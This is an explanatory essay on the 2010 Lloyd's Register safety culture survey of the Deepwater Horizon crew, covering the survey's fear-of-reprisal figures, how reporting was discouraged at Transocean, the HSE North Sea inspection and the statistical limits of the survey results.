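# Transocean's 2010 safety culture survey, and whether such surveys would reveal fear of reporting at AI developers

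## The rig, its owner and what a safety culture survey measures

In March 2010 Lloyd's Register, a British firm that inspects and certifies ships and offshore rigs, surveyed the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, about safety. The rig's owner, Transocean, had ordered the study. About half the crew did not feel safe reporting some kinds of mistake, yet the reviewers judged the rig's safety culture robust. Five weeks later the rig exploded and eleven people died. Companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also depend on their staff to report what goes wrong. It is unclear whether a survey would detect similar fear among those staff, and who would see the answers. Answering these questions requires some definitions, because "safety" and "reporting" can each mean more than one thing.

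### The rig and the blowout

The Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that held its place above a well using satellite positioning and eight thrusters. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), an official account of the accident, Transocean owned the rig, which entered service in 2001, and supplied the drilling crew. The oil company BP leased both the rig and the crew. By April 2010 BP was paying $533,495 a day under the contract, and about $1 million a day including fuel and other services.

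BP held the right to drill, and its engineers on shore designed the well. BP also had two "well site leaders" on the rig at a time. They made the important decisions about drilling, and Transocean's employees carried out most of them. Of the 126 people aboard on the day of the accident, 79 worked for Transocean, seven for BP and the rest for other contractors. A Transocean driller who disliked a BP decision therefore had to think about both his own superiors and those at BP, his employer's customer.

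The Macondo well lay 48 miles from shore under about 5,000 feet of water. By 20 April 2010 the drilling was finished and the crew was closing the well temporarily. Cement at the bottom of the well and the weight of a heavy fluid above it, called drilling mud, were meant to keep the oil and gas down. The cement had failed to seal. A pressure test that day clearly showed the leak, but the BP and Transocean staff on the rig agreed that the well had passed. They went on replacing the mud with seawater, which is lighter, until at about 8:50 in the evening the pressure in the well was too low to keep oil and gas from entering.

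Drillers call such an inflow a kick. A crew that notices one early can usually close the well and pump in heavier mud. The rig's data showed signs of this kick from 9:01, but the crew did not recognise it until gas was in the pipe leading up to the rig. The gas ignited within ten minutes of their first response. They had activated the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed, too late to prevent the explosion.

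Nine of the eleven people killed were Transocean employees. *From Moratorium to 10 Rigs* quotes BP's investigators, who counted another 17 injured. The fire burned for 36 hours until the rig sank, and oil flowed for 87 days. The National Commission put the spill at more than four million barrels.

### Safety culture and safety climate

Safety culture means the shared values and habits that decide how much weight an organisation gives to safety when it conflicts with other aims. The conflict matters because any company will favour safety when it is free. On a rig that costs $1 million a day, an hour spent checking a doubtful reading costs about $40,000, so what the crew does in that hour is better evidence of its safety culture than the safety manual is. The National Commission also gives a more popular definition, doing the right thing even when no one is watching. This suggests why safety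 culture is hard to measure, since people may behave differently when they are observed.

Safety climate is narrower than safety culture. It is what employees say about safety when asked at one moment, which is what a questionnaire records. The two terms are easy to confuse, and Lloyd's Register treated them as one in the title of its report for Transocean, a review of "Safety Culture/Climate".

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) uses the work of Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist who divided culture into levels, to address how far answers about climate can serve as evidence of culture. The Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents, draws those levels as an iceberg. Visible practices, such as procedures and daily behaviour, are above the waterline, along with the values a company states in its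 policies and speeches. The values people really act on are below it, and deeper still are assumptions so basic that the people who hold them may never have put them into words.

A questionnaire can easily measure stated values. It can also measure some less visible attitudes, if people are aware of them and willing to write them down, and fear of punishment may be one of these. It cannot measure underlying assumptions, because people cannot report beliefs they do not know they hold. For example, the crew told Lloyd's Register that Transocean's THINK process, a routine for assessing the risks of a task before starting it, was sound. The Board found that the company had not properly put its planning and risk management processes into practice at Macondo. The crew may well have been sincere, but they were describing the process as they understood it, and a questionnaire cannot show whether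 that description matches the work.

The Board advises comparing what a company proclaims with what its people do, and treating any gap as evidence of the company's real values. This is sensible, but it requires much more of a reviewer than a survey does. The Board made its own comparison years after the accident, when it had interviews and internal company documents and knew where to look.

### Personal safety and process safety

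On a drilling rig, personal safety means preventing injuries to individual workers, such as those from falls or dropped tools. Process safety means preventing rare disasters, such as blowouts and explosions, by maintaining technical and procedural barriers, including the cement that seals the well. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council's *Macondo Well Deepwater Horizon Blowout* (2012) warns that a company can be good at personal safety without being good at process safety, because large accidents mostly have causes that injury programmes do not address.

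The usual measure of personal safety is the lost-time incident, an injury that keeps a worker off the job. The Deepwater Horizon had an excellent record by this measure. According to the trade magazine ISHN, David Michaels, then head of the US workplace safety regulator, told a conference that on the day the rig exploded, it was receiving a plaque for seven years without a lost-time injury. The Chemical Safety Board describes executives touring the rig at the time of the accident, partly to celebrate its injury record and partly to share lessons from an injury on another rig.

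The rig's seven years without a lost-time incident were real, but they were evidence about minor injuries, not about the risk of a blowout. Minor injuries are common enough that a falling rate is meaningful, while blowouts are so rare that even a badly run rig can go its whole life without one. *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018), the National Academies' account of a workshop, includes an event from those years described by Lillian Espinoza-Gala, a former offshore worker who served on an independent study group on the Deepwater Horizon disaster. She said that in May 2008 a mechanic left a ballast valve partly changed and did not document it. The rig nearly sank, and two of the crew had to swim underwater to close the valve, but a count of lost-time incidents would not include the event.

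The Deepwater Horizon was not the only site with a good safety record before a disaster. The Chemical Safety Board cites a Phillips chemical plant that had run for several million working hours without a lost-time incident before explosions killed 23 workers in 1989. BP's chief executive praised the company's Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" in safety in 2004, and an explosion there killed 15 people the following March. A drilling company can measure process safety by counting kicks or timing how long its crews take to respond to them. But Transocean's president, Steven Newman, complained to his managers in September 2009 that the company's supposed early-warning measures were "all just different incident metrics" and had nothing to do with preventing accidents.

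According to the Board, the Deepwater Horizon's crew felt good about safety on the rig and judged it by lost-time incidents. A worker who agrees with the survey statement "this is a safe rig" may therefore be giving an accurate opinion about slips and falls, but readers can learn little from the answer about the safety of the well unless the statement names that hazard.

### Three kinds of reporting

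"Fear of reporting" has a similar ambiguity. It lumps together at least three acts, and they expose a worker to different people.

In an error report, a worker reports their own mistake or an incident they were part of. The mechanic who left the ballast valve half changed would have had to make one, and the obvious risk of doing so was to himself. Espinoza-Gala said that the near-sinking went unreported and that federal regulators learned of it only after the blowout. The company may have been more responsible for the failure to report than the mechanic, since someone in its office would have noticed that the rig had lost four days of work.

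In a hazard report, a worker describes a danger he has noticed, whoever caused it. The everyday hazard report on the Deepwater Horizon was the START card, named for See, Think, Act, Reinforce, Track. Transocean required everyone aboard to fill in one card a day about safe or unsafe behaviour. One crew member wrote a card about a colleague who had entered part of the rig without safety glasses. Such a card puts the colleague at more risk than the writer. Workers told the Chemical Safety Board that they had seen people fired over a bad card, and that crew members tried not to inform on one another. A worker can therefore withhold a card to protect a colleague, even if he isn't afraid for himself.

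An upward challenge is an objection to a decision made by senior management. Jason Anderson, one of the Transocean supervisors who directed drilling on the rig, made an objection that was nearly a pure example. According to Espinoza-Gala, Anderson and the driller Dewey Revette were told on 7 March 2010 to drill faster. Anderson told the senior engineer and BP's well site leader how fragile the well had already proved. Tempers rose, but Anderson and Revette drilled faster, and the next day the well took a kick, which the crew was slow to notice.

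Espinoza-Gala said that Anderson blamed himself for missing the kick and thought his anger at the order had perhaps distracted him. Transocean's internal report attributed the kick to drilling into abnormal pressure, gave few details and proposed no corrective action. Anderson had objected to the customer's representative in person, but the report did not mention the mistake he privately thought was his own. His case suggests that someone who objects openly to an order may still not report his own mistake, though nothing shows that fear kept this one out of the report. Perhaps nobody asked him. Anderson died on 20 April, and the story rests partly on testimony from survivors and from his widow and father.

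It is just as easy to imagine the opposite, a roustabout who readily admits dropping a wrench but would never tell BP that its schedule was dangerous. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council also separate some of these acts in their list of the traits of a good safety culture. One entry covers raising concerns without fear of retaliation. Another covers a subordinate who does not hesitate to question a supervisor, or a contractor's employee who questions the operating company. Neither mentions admitting one's own mistake. A survey that asks only whether people feel free to raise safety concerns can therefore get a sincere "yes" from someone who would hide an error, and the crew's answers to Lloyd's Register showed something close to that split.

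### Just culture

The usual answer to fear of reporting errors is a just culture, meaning a workplace where people can report honest mistakes without punishment. People conceal their mistakes if every one brings discipline. Recklessness is still punished, because careful workers would otherwise conclude that care does not matter.

Before he speaks, a worker has to guess whether his manager will treat what happened as a slip or as recklessness. An undocumented ballast valve, for example, could be seen as a mistake at the end of a long shift or as reckless. The mechanic can't learn from a written policy which it will be, so he will go by what happened to the last person in his position. This is why a few stories about firings can outweigh any number of assurances, and why the Chemical Safety Board faulted Transocean's management for neither acting on the crew's worries about START cards nor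 working to change how the crew saw the cards.

Reports of smaller events matter a great deal to a company with few accidents, because they are most of what it has to learn from. Newman testified at the trial over the disaster that the difference between a dangerous incident and an actual injury is sometimes "nothing more than luck". According to the Jackson Free Press, he gave the example of equipment that falls to the deck without hitting anybody. Without such reports, a company can't tell whether a long period without accidents is due to sound barriers or luck. The National Commission thought that the offshore industry had mistaken a lack of major crises for safety, and that its business culture had given way to a false sense of security.

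A just culture is meant to bring events like the kick of 8 March to light. The crew responded slowly to it, and six weeks later a slow response to another kick in the same well destroyed the rig. The March event was no secret. BP's manager for the well later told company investigators that the response had been "very poor", and that Transocean's rig manager believed the crew "had screwed up". But according to a slide presentation by the Chemical Safety Board, BP examined the event only as a problem of geology, with the aim of losing less drilling time, and its discussions with Transocean were verbal and informal. An advisory that Transocean had written after an earlier incident did not reach the Deepwater Horizon's crew, or anyone else outside the North Sea. Protecting staff from punishment would not have fixed this. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council observe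 that staff avoid underreporting when they see that their reports matter to the organisation. A crew that doesn't see this can stop reporting without being afraid of anyone.

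## Four deaths and two inquiries into Transocean's culture, 2009

Transocean ordered the culture review because of deaths on its other rigs. In 2009 four of its workers died in separate accidents within 92 days, and the company temporarily stopped work across its fleet. Chief executive Steven Newman explained the decision in March 2013, at the trial over the disaster. When a plaintiffs' lawyer pressed him on the deaths, he conceded that the only possible conclusion was "we had a problem", the Associated Press reported. He had ordered an independent review of the company's safety management system because of the deaths and a number of "high-potential incidents", which hurt nobody but easily could have. *Transocean Chief Admits Crew Shortcomings in Oil Spill*, a New York Times clipping on India Environment Portal, reports that he had known at the time that "we needed to do something".

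Newman was speaking three years later, at a trial over his company's share of the blame, so he had a reason to present the review as a prompt response. But company documents from the time support his account. Transocean told shareholders in its 2009 annual report that four employees had died and that it had begun a thorough review of safety systems across the fleet. The board also withheld executives' bonuses for the year. Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011) quotes the board's compensation committee, which wanted to give executives more incentive to avoid deaths and to promote "an incident-free workplace". Losing bonuses over deaths could make executives take deaths more seriously, but it could also make them prefer to hear about fewer incidents.

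### What the deaths showed

One of the four was very probably a roustabout, or deckhand, on the Cajun Express, a Transocean rig in the Gulf of Mexico. *Investigation of Fatality* (Breaux, Coco and colleagues, 2010) is the report on his death for the Minerals Management Service, then the federal offshore regulator. On 3 September 2009 he was acting as lookout for a colleague who was moving drill pipe with an overhead machine. While the lookout was out of sight, the colleague drove the machine about 16 feet back along its track, and it crushed the lookout's head against a support.

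The investigators concluded that the cause was the operator's failure to check that the area was clear or to stop work. They listed as contributing causes management's failure to provide enough training about the machine's hazards, enough supervision, or any guidelines for people working near it. The study guide for the operators' written test was essentially the test with the answers filled in. The deck crews had gone through four written THINK plans before the accident, but none covered this task. As at Macondo, a planning process existed, but the crew had not applied it to the work that proved dangerous.

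Transocean's overall injury figures did not reflect such problems. In the annual report passage that disclosed the four deaths, the company also reported its lowest-ever rate of recordable injuries, 0.77 per 200,000 hours worked, or less than one injury a year for every 100 full-time employees. The rate counts each injury once, so a death has the same weight as a cut that needs stitches. Such rates reveal little about the risk of blowouts, and in 2009 Transocean's was a poor guide even to the risk of individual workers being killed.

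Some of the company's executives seem to have seen a deeper problem. According to Bloomberg, the lawyer John deGravelles told the court that executives had written internal memos about the firm's "lost safety culture" about a year before the blowout. If the quotation is fair, the executives thought Transocean had once had a safety culture worth keeping. But the quotation comes from an opposing lawyer, not from Newman, and it is unclear who wrote the memos or what they thought the company had lost.

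*Gavels in the Gulf*, Oil & Gas IQ's summary of the trial, mentions that the plaintiffs also questioned Newman about six "riser unloading" events in 2009, which had more to do with blowouts. The riser is the pipe that connects the rig to the well on the seabed. If gas gets into it, the gas expands as it rises and can throw the drilling mud out at the top, as it did on the Deepwater Horizon. Newman may have had some of these process safety events in mind when he spoke of high-potential incidents, but his example in court was equipment falling to the deck, a personal safety issue. Transocean therefore began the review largely in response to accidents that kill one worker at a time.

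### When Transocean ordered the review

Many accounts date Transocean's order for the review to just before the blowout. This date appears to have originated in an August 2010 New York Times story, which survives in a copy from NBC News, *Gulf oil rig's owner had safety issue at 3 other wells*. According to that story, Transocean commissioned the review a month before the disaster, in response to "a series of serious accidents and near-hits". ProPublica's *Despite Internal Concerns About Rig Safety, Transocean Says It's Shielded* repeated the date, and CBS News' *Oil Rig Co. Had Issues at 3 More Wells* gave the month as March.

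Lloyd's Register gave different dates in a statement to the trade news site Energy Voice. It said that Transocean had commissioned the culture review in November 2009 and the equipment assessment, by Lloyd's Register's subsidiary ModuSpec, in March 2010. Earlier in the same article, Energy Voice repeated the claim that Transocean ordered the culture review "just a month before the disaster".

Two other sources point to an earlier start. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board cites an internal Transocean notice of 21 October 2009 announcing the launch of an evaluation of safety processes and culture. Marine Link's *The Macondo Spill Trial* (2013) says Transocean engaged Lloyd's Register in September. All these dates may be right if the company approached the firm in September, told its staff in October and signed the contract in November, but this sequence is a guess. The notice shows that Transocean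 had decided on the review by late October, six months before the blowout.

The mistake probably arose because the Times obtained the two studies together. Its first story, in July 2010 (reposted in part by the blog Planned Society, 2010), described the crew survey as one of two Transocean reports in the paper's possession. Both came from the Lloyd's Register group and covered the Deepwater Horizon. Lloyd's Register also visited the rigs for the culture review in March 2010, the same month that Transocean ordered the equipment assessment, so it would have been easy to attach the date of that order to the culture review.

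The date of the order affects how one interprets Transocean's motives. A review ordered in March 2010 might have been a reaction to trouble at Macondo, where the well took a kick on 8 March, but one ordered in autumn 2009 can't have been. None of the four deaths can have happened on the Deepwater Horizon, because the rig had gone seven years without a lost-time incident. It was one of four Gulf rigs in a wider review that also covered the Houston headquarters. The correct date also makes Transocean look slower, because about five months passed between the launch notice and the rig visits. The summary report for the North America division is dated 2 July 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon had sunk.

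### The inspection of four North Sea rigs

In 2009 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, also conducted an inquiry into Transocean's culture, which the company had not ordered. HSE inspected four of Transocean's 18 North Sea rigs. Its team for human and organisational factors did the work, according to Gordon & Elias's *Transocean* (2010), a blog post by a maritime law firm that was openly hostile to the company. The firm wrote that HSE had noticed large differences between rigs, with the number of reported incidents ranging from 0 to 15 over two years. A rig that reported none may have been safe, or its crew may have kept quiet.

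The inspectors interviewed about 150 workers and managers. HSE gave Transocean the report in February 2010, and TIME (2010) later saw its six-page summary. HSE's main conclusion was that the most prominent sign of Transocean's culture was "discipline, blame and zero tolerance". The company gave little thought to fatigue, distraction, poor communication or faulty equipment as reasons things go wrong. Process Engineering's *Spotlight on safety* (2010) quotes a related criticism, that Transocean had not considered the human contribution to safety "in a structured and systematic manner".

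Transocean had a procedure meant to prevent unfair blame, the "just culture decision tree". According to Gordon & Elias, HSE found that it led investigators quickly to the question of whom to blame, and away from wider causes such as fatigue. HSE also objected that the company's safety policy stressed personal responsibility, when incidents tend to result from failures of management control. The same emphasis appeared outside the North Sea. Breaux and colleagues, investigating the death in the Gulf, quote the August 2009 edition of Transocean's safety manual, which required staff to be "responsible and accountable for their behavior and for their own safety".

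The blame affected how staff worked and what they reported. The trade magazine SHP quotes HSE's finding that staff were trying to avoid risky tasks in case they made a mistake and lost their jobs. They expected to be punished if they were involved in an accident, and as a result "some events go unreported". HSE had therefore linked fear of reporting errors to missing reports before Lloyd's Register surveyed the Deepwater Horizon.

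HSE also reported that workers on more than one rig complained of "bullying, aggression, harassment, humiliation and intimidation" by offshore managers, and that some showed symptoms of stress that could affect safety. According to TIME, those who were bullied felt unable to raise it because the managers might blame them. They had few other people to tell, because senior managers stayed on shore apart from what HSE called "VIP trips with superficial tours of the rig", and there were few safety representatives offshore.

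HSE also credited Transocean with strengths. Many workers were loyal and had stayed for years, the company put effort into training and safety meetings, and the inspectors were convinced that senior managers were committed to their workers' safety. Gordon & Elias, who were not trying to make Transocean look good, also list support for the "Time Out for Safety" programme, which let anyone from executives to labourers stop a job.

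A crew may support stopping unsafe work but still hide incidents, because a worker who reports an incident may be supplying evidence against himself, whereas one who prevents an accident by calling a time out can, in principle, expect thanks. Jake Molloy, who organised offshore workers for the RMT union, thought workers had come to fear doing either. He told TIME that after Transocean dismissed people, their colleagues became less likely to report accidents or call time outs. Molloy was campaigning against the company, but his job also involved dealing with its workers.

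### How the HSE report came out

Transocean had the HSE report for about two months before the blowout, but the public learned of it only in September. Someone leaked it to the RMT, and *US rig owner Transocean accused of compromising safety in North Sea* (Macalister, 2010) first reported it in the Guardian. The timing was awkward for the company because a House of Commons committee was about to question its UK managing director, Paul King, about deepwater drilling.

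Transocean first responded by presenting the report as favourable. In a statement that Energy Voice printed before the hearing, the company said HSE had confirmed its commitment to a culture of "trust and respect". It grouped the regulator's inspection with a review it had bought from Lloyd's Register, calling such assessments "a key part of the company's philosophy of continuous review and improvement".

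King took a different line with the MPs. *Transocean denies staff bullied over safety fears in North Sea* (Mason, 2010) reported that he accepted the report contained "positives and negatives". But according to Energy Voice, he said that the bullying findings rested on "isolated cases" and that people needed to read the whole report. Hardly anyone outside HSE and Transocean could do so, because HSE said it was not a public report and would not discuss it in detail.

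King also cited an exercise involving 500 of the company's 1,200 staff, which had found no sign of widespread intimidation. This was a much larger group than HSE's 150, but a worker whose manager bullies him has an obvious reason not to tell the company, so much depends on who asked the questions and whether staff could answer anonymously. King's objection still has some merit, because HSE had visited four of the 18 rigs and the passages that reached the press don't give the number of people who had complained. The bullying could have been the work of a few managers.

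Wired-Gov's *MPs publish report on UK deepwater drilling* (2011) records that the committee noted contradictions between HSE's reports of bullying and the industry's assurances that it would protect whistleblowers. The committee did not settle the matter, but its chairman, Tim Yeo, said that rig operators must make it easier for staff to raise concerns without fear.

### Who controlled the two inquiries

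HSE itself decided to inspect Transocean and chose which rigs to visit and what to ask. Transocean commissioned and paid Lloyd's Register to carry out its review because it wanted to understand its own safety culture, and it could choose whether to hire the firm again. A client can decide a study's scope even if it leaves the wording of the questions to the experts. HSE was a government body and did not need Transocean's goodwill to keep operating, though the head of the industry's trade association warned at the same Commons hearing that public spending cuts could damage HSE's expertise.

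This doesn't necessarily make HSE's findings more accurate. Workers may use a regulator's visit to complain about a manager they dislike, or may tell an inspector less than they would tell a consultant because they worry about getting the company in trouble. The two inquiries also covered different crews in different seas. If Lloyd's Register was less critical than HSE, the reason could be its relationship with the client, its methods or a difference between the rigs.

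HSE's independence gave outsiders less access to its results than one might expect. Lloyd's Register described its work for Transocean as confidential, and the press obtained it only after the blowout. HSE's report went to the company's managers, and the union that represented offshore workers saw it only through a leak. HSE did keep its own copy and could issue enforcement notices, but it issued none as a result of the report.

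## What Lloyd's Register asked and found on the Deepwater Horizon, March 2010

Two reviewers from Lloyd's Register were aboard the Deepwater Horizon from 12 to 16 March 2010. They arrived to ask about incidents and blame four days after the kick of 8 March, a serious incident to which some of the crew had responded slowly. The law firm Parker Waichman, summarising the first New York Times story about the review, wrote that the two held focus groups and one-on-one interviews with at least 40 Transocean workers. The crew also answered a questionnaire, which the reviewers called a "perception survey".

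### Whom the reviewers asked

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) dates the whole review to 9–26 March. Besides the Deepwater Horizon and the Houston headquarters, the review covered three other rigs in the Gulf, which Energy Voice names as the Development Driller II, the Discoverer Clear Leader and the Marianas. The Marianas began drilling the Macondo well in October 2009, before the Deepwater Horizon took over. The National Commission wrote in *Lessons Learned*, the safety culture part of its final report, that the research involved hundreds of employees.

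Transocean had 79 staff on the Deepwater Horizon on the day of the accident. If as many were aboard in March, 40 interviews would have covered about half of them. The accounts of the interviews mention only Transocean workers, and not others who mattered to process safety, such as the Sperry Drilling staff who watched the well for kicks along with Transocean's drillers.

The three methods differ in how much privacy they give workers. In a focus group, a worker's colleagues hear what he says and may repeat it. In a private interview only the reviewer hears him, but the reviewer is working for his employer. A questionnaire can offer more privacy than either, though it doesn't allow follow-up questions. The reviewers' praise for the rig appears to rest heavily on what people told them in person, while the figures on fear came from the questionnaire. The difference in method may therefore explain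 some of the tension between the praise and the figures.

### What the crew praised

The reviewers judged the rig favourably overall. They found it "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. In the passages the U.S. Chemical Safety Board quotes, they described a strong team culture and mutual trust between crews. They called the rig's safety culture "robust, largely fair, and inclusive", and thought it was contributing to a just culture.

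Several findings supported this judgement. Most participants felt empowered on safety, and almost everyone felt able to raise a safety concern and expected action if the problem could be fixed on the rig. Workers several times praised supervisors for backing legitimate concerns, and the reviewers thought it clear that supervisors passed issues to more senior managers when appropriate. *Gulf rig worker survey showed safety concerns* (2010), a Reuters story based partly on a summary that Transocean provided, adds that workers viewed the rig's managers very positively.

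These answers more likely reflect the crew's real trust in the people they worked with than flattery. They complained freely about the company's maintenance, safety cards and investigations, so they were evidently willing to tell a consultant hired by their employer things the employer would not like.

But the reviewers noted that the crew felt they had little influence beyond the rig, at "Divisional or Corporate levels". A deckhand could get a broken handrail repaired by telling his supervisor, though he didn't expect his opinion to count for much if the repair needed money or time that only Houston could approve.

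The crew also praised the lost-time incident rate, their usual yardstick for safety, as a "key driver" in raising awareness and promoting safe behaviour.

### Several versions of the fear figure

The review is best known for its finding on fear of reprisal, but accounts of it differ on how many of the crew were afraid and what they feared.

| Source | Who answered | What they reportedly felt | Share |
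|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Coast Guard, quoting the review | Everyone in the perception survey | They worked with a fear of reprisal if an incident or near hit occurred | 43.6% |
| Energy Voice, citing the Times | Workers on the four rigs | They feared reprisals for reporting problems | 43% |
| Energy Voice, citing the Times | Workers on the Deepwater Horizon | They feared reprisals for reporting problems | About 54% |
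| *Lessons Learned* | Crew of the Deepwater Horizon | Some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations | 46% |
| Reuters | Workers on the Deepwater Horizon | They could report certain mistakes without reprisal | Fewer than half |

Of these, only the Coast Guard's version quotes the review directly, and the quoted sentence summarises the answers without reproducing the question. The exact wording of the questions is therefore uncertain, and the versions describe different fears. "If an incident or near hit occurred" is about the consequences of being involved in an event, whether or not the worker reports it. "Reporting unsafe situations" seems to mean reporting a hazard, and "certain mistakes" seems to mean reporting an error. The National Commission's version also covers colleagues' fears, so a worker who has no fear himself could agree with it because he knows one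 person who is afraid.

The 43% is almost certainly the 43.6% with the decimal dropped. Both figures describe all the rigs together. The page numbers stamped on the court documents support this. The Coast Guard found its figure on the eleventh page of a 193-page file, and the Chemical Safety Board's quotations about the Deepwater Horizon begin about 75 pages later. The Coast Guard later writes of fear among "almost half of the crew members questioned", which a reader could easily take to mean the Deepwater Horizon's crew.

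### Whether 54% and 46% are the same answer

The two figures for the Deepwater Horizon, 46% and 54%, add up to 100, so they may come from the same survey question. If 46% said they could report a mistake without reprisal, a journalist could have subtracted this from 100 and written that 54% feared reprisals. This would fit the Reuters account, in which fewer than half felt able to report. The National Commission would then have mistaken the 46% who felt able to report for the share who feared reprisals.

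The press may instead have made the error. If 46% agreed that some of the workforce feared reprisals, the Commission was right and the press attributed the fear to the wrong group. The Commission's phrase "some of the workforce" is specific enough that its staff probably took it from the questionnaire or the reviewers' text. Reuters only weakly supports the press version, because it was following up the Times' story and may have adopted the same reading.

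A third possibility is that the figures come from two questions, perhaps one about the respondent's own position and one about colleagues. Both figures are close to 50%, so it would not be surprising if they added up to 100% by chance.

The simplest explanation is that the figures come from a single answer, but nothing in these accounts proves it or shows which reading is correct. If the questionnaire offered "neither agree nor disagree" as an answer, the 54% would be misleading even if the subtraction was right, because it would count undecided workers as fearful. "About half" is as precise as the evidence allows. Choosing between the figures barely changes how common fear appears to have been on the rig, but it greatly affects whether the rig looks worse than others.

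### What 40 answers can show

The number of questionnaires completed on the rig is also uncertain. The figure of at least 40 refers to interviews, and exactly 40 answers could not have produced the reported 46%, because 18 of 40 is 45% and 19 of 40 is 47.5%. With 41 answers, 19 would be 46% and the other 22 would be 54%. Forty is still a reasonable round number for estimating how much the result could have varied by chance.

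For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and n is the number of respondents. With p at one half and n at 40, this is 1.96 × √(0.25/40), or about 15.5 percentage points. A result of 54% would therefore be compatible with a true share of about 38% to 70% of the crew.

That formula assumes a population much larger than the sample. If the 40 came from a crew of only 79, the reviewers heard from about half of it, which leaves less uncertainty. Multiplying the margin by √((N − n)/(N − 1)), where N is the size of the crew, corrects for this. Here the factor is √(39/78), or about 0.71, which reduces the margin to 11 points. That margin is somewhat optimistic, because offshore crews work in rotation and more people belonged to the rig than were aboard at one time. If the full crew was twice 79, the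 margin would be about 13 points.

The survey is at best weak evidence that the Deepwater Horizon's crew was more afraid than the others. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four rigs supplied 40 answers and that 43.6% of all these workers reported fear. If the figure for the Deepwater Horizon was 54%, the other three must have averaged about 40%, a gap of 14 points. The margin of error for a difference between two samples is larger than for either sample alone, and here it is about 18 points, or 13 if half of each rig's crew answered. The gap would be within the first margin and barely outside the second. If the correct figure was 46%, the gap is about three points, well within both margins.

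The press comparison is therefore weak evidence that the Deepwater Horizon was unusual. The combined figure for the four rigs is more reliable. If 300 people answered, for example, its margin of error would be between five and six percentage points. The combined figure is also arguably more worrying for Transocean, because it is hard to blame one bad manager for fear that is about equally common on several rigs.

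These margins of error account only for chance in random sampling, and the sample was not random. The reviewers could question only those who were aboard that week, and workers on shift or asleep were harder to reach. The figure could be too low if workers who feared reprisal avoided interviews or gave safe answers, or too high if those with grievances were keener to take part.

A cruder calculation allows for nonresponse. If 22 of 40 respondents were afraid, and the other 39 members of the crew did not answer, anywhere from 22 to 61 of the 79 could have been afraid, or 28% to 77%. The extremes are unlikely, but the statistical margin does not rule them out.

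Even the lowest of these numbers would be a serious problem if the 22 included the people controlling the well, because only a few crew members could notice a kick or report having missed one. A single percentage for the whole rig counts a driller's fear of reporting the same as a painter's, and the public figures do not separate the two.

### Dropped objects, false cards and blame

The crew's comments show more clearly what they feared. According to the Times, one worker wrote of being terrified of being fired for dropping something from a height. The worker was not worried about hurting anyone, because barriers kept people out of the area below.

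The comment describes fear of reporting an error, or of being found out before reporting it. At the trial, Newman gave falling equipment as an example of an incident in which only luck prevents an injury. But a worker who drops a wrench unseen and expects to be fired has a strong reason to pick it up and keep quiet.

The Times also reported that many workers entered false data into START, the card system for recording safe and unsafe behaviour, and that nearly everyone the reviewers interviewed considered the system counterproductive. The reviewers concluded that the false data had distorted the company's perception of safety on the rig.

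Fear was probably only part of the cause. One card a day from each of 126 people comes to about 46,000 a year, and the crew is unlikely to have seen that many things worth recording. A worker with nothing to write could invent a harmless observation, and so could one who had seen a colleague do something dangerous but didn't want to get him fired. A manager in Houston couldn't tell the two cards apart and would think the crew was reporting diligently.

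Workers admitted to outside reviewers that they or their colleagues were falsifying safety records, which was presumably riskier than answering most of the questionnaire. The reviewers must have gained a fair amount of trust in five days. This makes it less likely that the crew gave favourable answers simply to please the company.

Nearly 40% of participants across the survey believed that Transocean used its investigations to assign blame, and the reviewers wrote that the fear of reprisal was "strongly related" to this.

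The Coast Guard found a different weakness in how Transocean investigated two events on the Deepwater Horizon in 2008. The first was the ballast-valve flooding in May. The second was in August, when the rig lost electrical power, and with it the ability to hold its position, for about two minutes. Transocean never investigated the power loss thoroughly enough to establish its precise cause.

The Coast Guard's account of the flooding also conflicts with Lillian Espinoza-Gala's statement that the near-sinking went unreported. The rig's master filed a written report with the Marshall Islands, where the rig was registered, and the Coast Guard's chronology lists the Coast Guard among those Transocean notified. The failure was that nobody investigated properly after the report. A crew that saw the company look for someone to blame after some incidents and show little curiosity about others would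 have had two reasons to doubt that reporting was worth the trouble.

### Maintenance and hazards the crew did not see

Workers told the reviewers that drilling took priority over planned maintenance and that equipment was unreliable as a result. According to Energy Voice, various workers on the four rigs claimed Transocean was systematically deferring maintenance to save money.

Other evidence supports the complaint. In September 2009 BP's auditors found 390 maintenance jobs on the Deepwater Horizon, many of them high priority, that were more than 30 days overdue and represented 3,545 hours of work. When the auditors checked again on 29 March 2010, two weeks after the reviewers left, numerous items from the audit were still unresolved. The crew attributed the August 2008 blackout to a faulty governor, the device that controls an engine's speed. An inspection found that it had run more than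 15,000 hours past its recommended maintenance.

The count of overdue jobs probably overstated the backlog. Transocean had introduced new maintenance software, and according to notes in the National Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report*, it showed duplicates and marked jobs with no recorded history as due immediately. The rig's chief electronics technician testified that one job could appear up to four times. But the software can't explain all of BP's findings, because BP also asked Transocean to keep the rig out of service until it had completed some of the repairs, including one to a bent arm on the machine that handles drill pipe.

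The crew's complaints about maintenance were a kind of challenge to management, since they concerned priorities that the crew attributed to the company. The workers were apparently willing to complain to a consultant, but it is unclear whether they would have complained to the executives responsible. They had told the reviewers that they did not expect those executives to listen.

The reviewers also recorded problems that the crew could not be expected to report. *Lessons Learned* quotes their conclusion that Transocean's crews "don't always know what they don't know". Front-line workers could believe they knew about all the hazards when they very likely did not. According to Energy Voice, one reason was that the company had promoted many crew members and front-line supervisors before they had enough experience to appreciate the dangers.

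This finding gives more reason to doubt the reassuring answers than the fear figure does. A worker can honestly say that he would report any danger he saw, but this is little protection against a danger he doesn't recognise. He may also misjudge whether the rig has enough staff. On the Deepwater Horizon, 15% of the crew felt that there were not always enough people to carry out work safely. The other 85% may have been right, or they may have underestimated what safe work required.

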